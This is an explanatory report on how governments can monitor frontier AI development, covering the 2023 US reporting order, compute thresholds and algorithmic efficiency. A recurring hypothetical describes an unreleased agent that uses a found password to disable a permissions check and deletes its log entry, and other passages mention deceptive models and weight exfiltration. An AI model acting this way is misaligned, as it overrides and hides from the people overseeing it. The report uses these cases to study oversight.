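# Government visibility into frontier AI development and its effect on catastrophic risk

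## What government visibility means and how it could lower risk

Government visibility into frontier AI is a government's ability to know, in time to act, what the developers of the most capable AI models are building, how their systems behave and what has gone wrong. Most of this information starts out inside those few companies, known as frontier developers. Their staff see a model's test results first, and only they hold the logs of what it did on the company's own machines. Governments learn some of this from disclosures required by law, some from employees who speak up, and some from their own staff, who test models or trace computer chips.

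The case for government visibility rests on the possibility of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or the loss of a country's free institutions. Officials who learned early that a model could help someone build a weapon might be able to do something about it, though much of the difficulty is in whether they would.

### Four pathways to catastrophe

Researchers have not agreed on how to categorize catastrophic AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects earlier schemes with two, three or four categories, and the categories rarely match. The four pathways used here are misuse, accident, misalignment and power grabs. The definitions of the first three come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), which sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, intends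 harm.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system has no information that harm will follow. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) running a power grid might overload a line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but that human checkers accept. They use "knows" very broadly, so that even a bias picked up in training can count as knowledge.

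A power grab is the use of AI by a person or a small group to take or keep control that no law or vote gave them. For example, a chief executive could secretly train the company's agents to obey him above everyone else, then sell them to the ministries that run the police and the courts. Shah and colleagues have no heading for this risk, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the concentration of power inside AI companies and insiders' misuse of powerful systems among the risks that outsiders cannot currently assess. A government could also carry out a power grab, which complicates any plan to give governments more information.

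Shah and colleagues expect accidents to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. That may be right, but it assumes that developers do this engineering, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### Training compute and internal deployment

A government that wants to monitor the most powerful models must first decide which models those are. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take almost 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days. Training on that scale needs a data centre and a great deal of money.

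A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) offered 10^26 operations as an example. They liked the method because it is simple and objective, and because developers know before training starts whether the rules will apply. They also noted that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability each year. Toner and Fist, two think-tank researchers who summarised a series of workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, warned that developers could get creative in how they count compute, much as people split large payments because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Even a well-placed threshold only identifies which developers to ask, and officials still have to find out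 what the models can do.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues think this is too narrow and include any model that does privileged work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if the public can also buy access to it. Their definition seems more useful for a regulator, since much of the danger depends on what the model can access inside the company.

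When a company releases a model publicly, customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, which produces evidence whether or not the developer wants it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such evidence. The internal version may well be riskier, because companies often run it with fewer safeguards and may let it change code or start training runs. At nuclear plants, by contrast, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with live monitoring data.

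### Five links in a chain

For visibility to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to happen in order: something occurs that could serve as a warning, someone notices it, someone reports it to the government, officials understand it, and they can and do act on it.

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses an unreleased model to work on the training code for its successor. When a permissions check blocks its task, the model finds an engineer's password in an old file, uses it to disable the check, finishes the task and deletes the log entry. The incident harms no one, but nobody had asked the model to use the password, disable the check or delete the entry.

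To notice the incident, the company needs a second copy of its logs and someone to compare the two copies. Suppose an engineer compares them nine days later and discovers the incident. If she had not, the company would have had nothing to report, even under a strict reporting law.

When an employee tells her manager about an AI incident, the company's lawyers ask whether they have to report it. That depends on how the law defines a reportable incident, and the definition can be narrow. *Deviant Machines* (2026) interprets California's reporting law in a way that appears to exclude nearly every agent incident in its study. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons a company might stay quiet, including damage to its reputation, legal liability and the fear that competitors will not report their own incidents. It adds that a duty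 to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A poorly designed reporting duty could therefore lead to fewer problems being found.

Suppose the company does report the incident, and an official receives two pages about a changed permission. The cause could be a bug, unusual instructions that night, or a tendency of the model to conceal what it does whenever a rule gets in the way. To find out, the official would need the agent's full record, probably access to the model, and the skill to rerun the episode. Kolt and colleagues say that any government body receiving such reports should have tight information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They think governments will need significant time and talent to build this capacity.

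Suppose the agency concludes that the concealment is habitual. It could press the developer to cut the agent's permissions, or warn other companies. Without legal powers it can only ask, and it may not push hard if a minister is counting on the company's next data centre. Meanwhile the model has kept writing code for its successor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a reason why delay is so harmful. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the finished model runs on a few, and one government may never be able to convince another that every copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but the point about copies applies to milder policies too. For the most dangerous models, the same information is far more useful to a government before or during training than afterwards.

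A warning helps only if it is noticed, reported, understood and acted on. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of warnings would get through all four. Perfect reporting would raise that only to 51%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a country could pass a strict reporting law and still be caught unprepared.

### The channels

A channel is one route by which information reaches a government. These are the main ones:

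- Disclosure duties make developers publish or file documents about their models, their tests and their safety plans.
- Incident reports inform an agency that something has gone wrong, and some schemes also cover near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.
- Inspections and outside audits let officials or independent firms compare a company's paperwork with its practice.
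- Whistleblowers are employees who take to the authorities what their employer has not.
- Government testing institutes examine models with their own technical staff, often before release.
- Chip records show where computing power has gone, and location verification checks that an exported chip is where its licence says it is.
- Cloud records show who is renting computing power, provided that customer verification (also called know-your-customer, or KYC) has established who the renter really is.

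A second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. In the invented case, a whistleblower could have come forward even if the lawyers had decided to stay silent. But neither the whistleblower nor the lawyers could have helped if nobody had compared the logs, and records of chips or cloud customers would not have revealed the missing entry.

### Why one report can bear on several dangers

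Officials reading that first report would not know the cause, which the story above takes for granted. The agent may have covered its tracks (misalignment), a faulty clean-up script may have removed the log entry (accident), an outsider may have stolen the engineer's account (misuse), or an executive may have ordered the change and been happy to let the agent take the blame (the beginnings of a power grab). The same records would help an investigator tell these apart, so they are worth collecting even if the government doesn't know in advance which one to look for.

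Real events may also combine pathways. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company. The same information can also be relevant to several pathways. A test showing that a model can break into computer networks is evidence of what criminals could do with it and what it could do if its operator lost control. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models, and how senior they are. That would be as useful for assessing the risk of theft as for assessing the risk of a plot by the company's leaders.

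Government visibility changes the odds that someone puts the right safeguard in place in time, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. Safeguards act on the danger directly, like a filter that blocks requests for help with a toxin or a lock on the server that holds a model's weights. The EA Forum, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential security factor as something that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that would end humanity or ruin its future for good. Government visibility would qualify if officials used it well, but it could raise the risk if they used it badly.

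### From a research proposal to a company blueprint

The idea is older than the current generation of models. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to build their own systems for measuring AI capabilities and impacts, partly so they would depend less on third parties.

Two years later, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI made this part of a regulatory plan. They started from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. Regulators therefore need information about development itself, because waiting until harm is public would mean acting too late. The plan combined safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to make companies comply. Visibility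 would come from voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators would use this information for enforcement, which might extend to requiring licences to deploy a model or even to develop one.

After their workshops, Toner and Fist were convinced that visibility should come first, and called it "shovel-ready". They suggested a registry in which developers would report a large model's training compute, test results and security practices. They favored starting there partly because little else was ready. There was no agreed set of tests for a law to require, and few officials understood the technology. An office running a registry could at least begin to learn about it.

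Kolt and colleagues proposed what AI developers should report and to whom. Companies would share details of how they train their models only with government. They would report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to government, independent experts and other developers that file reports of their own. The proposal includes legal safe harbours to ease companies' fear of lawsuits. To protect reputations, it would also remove companies' names from some of the information their competitors see. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that these measures might not be enough, because companies might still misreport, by mistake or on purpose, and agencies might lack the capacity to respond.

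By June 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, was making much of the same case. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, states that "effective governance requires visibility" and calls for incident reporting, annual audits and whistleblower protection. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and eventually require a CAISI evaluation before developers release the most capable ones. In one area OpenAI goes further than the 2023 paper, calling for regular outside assessments of internal deployments and of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

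The blueprint is much weaker on what officials could do with the knowledge. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Anderljung and colleagues had kept licensing as an option. OpenAI's incident duty also covers only "deployed models". On a narrow reading, that would exclude the unreleased agent with the stolen password, and the government would have to rely on a periodic assessment to detect it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot block releases, but it also has a fair argument that a young agency should not take on powers faster than it can hire people to exercise them.

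### Two standing objections

One objection is that a government may need excessive surveillance to learn enough about AI development. Barnett's plan for verifying a halt to dangerous AI development illustrates how far monitoring could reach. States that do not trust the monitors on AI chips might demand to see every job the chips run. They might also track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, or enlist internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Ordinary reporting rules require nothing like this, but critics fear they could expand in this direction.

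The other objection is state misuse, in which officials use information gathered for safety to coerce, seize, favour or punish. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that power over frontier AI could serve narrow political interests or corrupt and authoritarian regimes, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the intended recipients of a report might misuse it. In the invented case, an official with a grudge against the company could use the deleted log entry as a pretext to delay its government contracts.

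## The 2023 US reporting order and its repeal

For less than fifteen months, the US government was legally entitled to much of the information that the 2023 proposals would have given regulators. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from frontier developers. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

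### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), works in many contexts, and is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

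A developer can't be sure in advance that a model will fit that description, so the order also set compute thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A well-funded university laboratory could probably reach the lower threshold, since a hundred chips running at 10^15 operations a second would do so in about 12 days.

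Companies above a threshold had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from tampering. They had to report who owned and possessed each model's weights, and how the company guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

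The word "any" left a large gap, because a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to share. Kolt and colleagues warned about this perverse incentive not to test. The interim list of tests also omits deception, which is part of the definition of a dangerous model.

Owners of large computing clusters separately had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. At that speed, the threshold equals about 50,500 chips. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic, and without it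 the threshold is roughly twice as many chips.

This was a high bar. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. One a tenth of the size would not have to be on the government's list, yet it could train a reportable model in about four months. For such a cluster, officials would have depended entirely on the developer's own report. (Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.)

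### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for setting the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The drafters may have taken the figure from Anderljung and colleagues, who had offered it as an example earlier in 2023, but the match is weak evidence of this because two groups could choose the same round number independently.

In September 2024 Commerce officials estimated that the lowest threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". They put the number of companies over the thresholds for models and clusters at "between zero and 15". The system would therefore cover few, if any, models at first and more as companies trained larger ones. That seems a sensible way to begin if the aim is to learn about the next generation of models, although it depends on Commerce updating the threshold, as the order told it to do.

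### A production statute as a source of information

Congress had not passed a law requiring any of this. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He used Title VII, which lets the president obtain records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. He did not use the Act's strongest powers, in Title I, which let the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers.

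Republicans objected almost at once. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that at a House hearing in December 2023, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Two months later, twenty state attorneys general wrote to Commerce, arguing that the act exists to promote production and that the order was an attempt to regulate a technology. In a passage Fox News quoted, they also warned that federal control over AI could serve "political ends", such as censoring a model's answers in the name of fighting disinformation.

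Representative Nancy Mace took up the legal argument in March 2024 at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said that emergency powers are meant for emergencies and that AI is not going away, so the new duty had no natural end date. In written testimony, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the president could direct many of the information-gathering efforts elsewhere in the order, but he put section 4.2 under the heading "Misuse of the Defense Production Act" (Chilson, 2024).

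In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo what AI developers had to do with wartime supply chains. "It's not tanks and missiles," she replied, but she said that AI, chips, satellites and drones are the technology of the modern world. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the reporting duty, published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). It responded that the Defense Production Act is for fixing shortages and that there was no shortage of AI.

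Commerce made a fuller case that September in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies could supply these models, whether the models were reliable enough for work where a mistake could kill someone, whether an enemy could disable them, and what enemies could do with them.

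The government seems to have had the better argument on the narrow legal question. The power to study an industry doesn't depend on a war or a shortage, and critics who said the act is only about production overlooked its provisions on information. They had a stronger case about the scope of this study. In its usual industrial surveys, Commerce asks mostly about things like employment, supply chains and finances. A permanent duty to hand over the results of tests on whether AI models could help make biological weapons is very different, and officials had to present it as research into defence supply.

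### One survey and a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That month, the White House claimed that companies had begun reporting, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) links the claim to this survey.

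The public knows very little about the answers. BIS wrote that it had collected information but named no respondents. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would be among the companies required to report, but the prediction concerned future models and does not show that any of them filed. Someone later requested the filings of those three companies and of Amazon, Meta and Anthropic through the records-request site MuckRock (*AI disclosures*). The Defense Production Act was a serious obstacle to the request, because it forbids publication of such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

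The September 2024 proposal would have made the survey quarterly. Any American company or individual planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to email BIS each quarter, as would anyone acquiring or building a large cluster. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, plus seven days for any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models. It also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second and no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data centre.

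BIS estimated that the reporting would take new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is two months of one person's time, a trivial burden for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run. The complaint that reporting would scare away innovators therefore looks weak, unless they are afraid of the government having the information at all.

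The worry about hacking deserves more attention. Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who said the reports would amount to a "target list" for foreign hackers. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. Two months earlier, Thea Kendler, who later signed the proposal, had told senators that the bureau's main licensing and enforcement systems dated from 2006 and 2008 (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026). The AI reports would not necessarily have been held on those systems, but their age is a reason to doubt the bureau's data security.

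### Would a warning have got through?

The order's duties began with training, so the government could still ask about a model that the company never released. This was the order's one real advantage in a case like that of the unreleased agent that deleted the log entry.

But section 4.2 did not require the company to compare its logs, so noticing the problem would still have depended on one careful engineer. The company also had no duty to report an incident when it happened. If the engineer found the missing entry on July 16, the day after a quarterly deadline, the next notification would be due on October 15. That notification only had to cover training runs and clusters, so BIS would then have to ask a question broad enough to cover the incident, and the company could take another 30 days to answer. The agent would keep its access throughout, for about four months in total.

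In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS asked for a voluntary route for individual employees and outsiders to report directly to BIS. With such a route, the engineer could have written to the bureau the same week.

The timetable worked better for information that changes slowly. A company that planned its training runs well ahead would have told BIS up to six months before a run started, and its answers to follow-up questions could have shown whether its security was good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the trained model. Few other sources would give officials that much notice. But a company that decided in late April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until July 15. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions, so its reply might have arrived in mid-August, days before a 116-day run finished.

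BIS staff would then have had to interpret the answers. Kendler told the senators that the bureau's funding had stayed at $191 million for two years while its workload grew. It was processing more than 42,000 export licences a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013. She said its needs included specialised in-house expertise. She was asking for money, so she had a reason to emphasise the bureau's limits, but it is unclear who at BIS would have judged whether a red-team result on pathogens was alarming.

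Officials would have found it even harder to act on a warning, because the proposal gave them no power to make a developer change a model, restrict an agent or delay a release. It mentions investing in the defence industry, choosing which models are safe for military use, and ensuring that safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate. Officials could have warned other agencies or pressed the company privately. They could also have used what they learned in export policy, since Kendler said the bureau's confidential surveys already informed its export controls. Export controls might have helped against foreign misuse, but they would have done little about a misaligned model inside an American company.

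### What the revocation removed

Trump rescinded the order and a list of other Biden measures with a single signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal. BIS had taken more than ten months to publish it, and the comment period closed 101 days before the inauguration. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule afterwards. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, because agencies normally have to propose a repeal and take comments first.

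The repeal did not remove BIS's legal power to ask questions. Its authority under the Defense Production Act came from a 2012 order, and Biden had told it to use that authority on AI. After January 2025, BIS presumably could have kept sending surveys, but it no longer had instructions to do so. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models made cooperation voluntary.

The government mainly lost the ability to follow a developer's plans, security and test results over several years. The proposed reports would have recorded changes since the January 2024 survey. Without those reports, officials had only one set of answers from early 2024, which was of little use a year or two later. Companies also have less reason to build a reporting team, and agencies have less reason to hire people who can read the reports, if the reporting duty may disappear at the next election. An act of Congress would last longer,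 though it might not be permanent. The Defense Production Act itself needs regular renewal, and its information powers were due to expire in September 2025 before Congress extended them for a year.

Biden's use of the Defense Production Act also set a precedent. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the 2023 reporting requirement makes it harder for the company to claim the act doesn't cover AI at all. Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which Rozenshtein considers far more coercive than the reporting requirement that Republicans had called overreach.

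## What training compute no longer reveals

Biden's order used training compute to decide which developers had to report, and the EU's AI Act uses it too, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Such a threshold picks out the right models only if the most dangerous ones also take the most compute to train. That was roughly true in 2023, but developers have since found several ways to make models more capable with less training.

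### Why compute looked like a good signal

The training compute of a standard language model is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training begins, so it can know in advance whether a threshold applies.

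Training compute also predicted a model's capabilities fairly well. Researchers had found scaling laws, which describe how models get better at predicting text as compute increases, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually ends up with a worse model. Large training runs also need a lot of expensive hardware, so a threshold does not affect small laboratories. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works.

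Heim and Koessler thought that some other measures, such as capability test results, were better guides to risk, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They therefore recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models officials should examine, and opposed using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, though perhaps gradually.

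### The same ability for less compute

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first that can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Better model designs, training methods and data will reduce the compute needed for the same ability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, another developer could match the model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If it falls sixfold each year, 2.8 × 10^24 would be enough, below the European threshold as well as the American one.

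The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's error at predicting text depends on its size, its training data and its date, and measured the efficiency gain as the effect of the date. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out everything developers do afterwards to improve the model.

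Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, to estimate how much a model's score rises when only compute changes. They counted any further improvement at the frontier as efficiency. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain each year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

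The highest estimate comes from MIRI, where Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the least training compute any model had used to reach each of a series of capability levels, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall per year. An average using the author's weights gave 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that some of the trends are based on too few models to be reliable.

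In the comments on the full post, a critic suspected that two models with unusually large compute budgets, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author removed them and still found falls of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. For the year to September 2026, the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold and the author forecast 20-fold. The critic still thought such numbers overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

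Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI post is about catch-up, or how soon someone can repeat an achievement with less compute. Other researchers study how far improved methods advance the frontier. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is also what matters for a threshold, since the worry is that a second developer will reach a dangerous capability without having to tell anyone. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to regulators, even though the method behind them is less reliable.

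*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviews this evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is more cautious. It compares gains in training with gains in running finished models and finds that both are close to the 2024 figure after adjusting for better hardware.

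The table shows how each rate would change the compute needed for a capability that first required 10^26 operations. The last column assumes a thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second.

| Yearly gain | Source | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 129 days |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 32 days |
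| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4.5 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 hours |

However, a small laboratory may not get the whole benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, a decade of progress may have yielded only a twentyfold gain, compared with a thousands-fold gain at the frontier. This is reassuring about people with very few chips, but the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent gain came from better data, which may help small runs more.

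Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold every year. If the sixfold estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and it would then cover many developers far from the frontier. Heim and Koessler recognized this problem and noted that there are also reasons to raise a threshold, for example if the models it covers turn out to be fairly harmless. The same threshold would also apply to developers whose methods differ greatly in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability.

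### Reasoning training and longer thinking

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding. Yet it very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The explanation is post-training, the work that follows pre-training. Developers once used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The total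 falls ninefold, so a model that would have been well over a compute threshold could end up well under it.

This also makes it harder to decide what to count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since the later stages usually added about 1% more compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and a rule that counted only pre-training would miss half the total. Epoch AI doubted that this pace could last much more than a year, and expected OpenAI's next generation of models to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

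The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model probably shrank that year. An official who watched only the size of that run would have concluded that the company was slowing down.

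A finished model can also do better if it works longer on each problem, which uses more compute at inference, the stage when people run the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a widely used index of capability when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not, though its training compute was the same in both cases. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. A small Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba used about a tenth of the training compute of a much larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. The smaller model cost more to run, however, because it wrote much longer answers.

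How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on how much it costs to run a model on a dangerous task. Barnett points out that if the task needs an enormous amount of inference, only large clusters could run the model, and governments might already be watching those. But the MIRI post cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At that price, inference costs wouldn't deter many criminals. The critic in the comments replied that today's models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that inference costs do matter for the hardest tasks these models can do.

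### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute to train. If a 10^26-operation model could be copied with the same share of compute, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 operations, and its developer would have nothing to report unless the law also counted the compute used to train the original. Even a law that counted the original might be difficult to enforce, because developers often don't disclose whether they have used distillation.

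Distillation still requires someone to train the expensive original model first, so a government that learned what the original could do would have some warning about the copies. That warning might be short, because Epoch AI expects, in its review of 2025, that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### Training over the internet

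A developer normally trains a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. With a model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each group of chips has to share about 200 gigabytes of proposed changes with the others after every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, this requires a connection of 160 gigabits a second, far beyond an ordinary internet line.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train a model across groups of chips that communicate much less often. Each group trains its own full copy of the model for several hundred steps. The groups then share their total changes, combine them into one updated model, and start again from that. In the paper's experiment, eight groups trained a model as good as one trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. If the groups in the example exchanged their 200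 gigabytes only every 500 steps, or every 83 minutes, they would need 0.32 gigabits a second, which a good home connection can carry.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods, which have very different consequences for governments. In one, a large company spreads a run across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Splitting a run this way would get around a rule like the one in the 2023 order, which counted only chips in a single data centre, but officials would still know which company to ask.

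The other use is training by many people who each contribute a few chips, so that no single building or company stands out. These runs have grown quickly from a small base. INTELLECT-1, an early one, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 operations. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone could help train over the internet. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives a trillion tokens for an internet run of this size, or about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. *Agora* (July 2026) presented Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics chips. This run was much smaller, at about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, but it reached 63% of a data centre's efficiency with machines that joined and left throughout.

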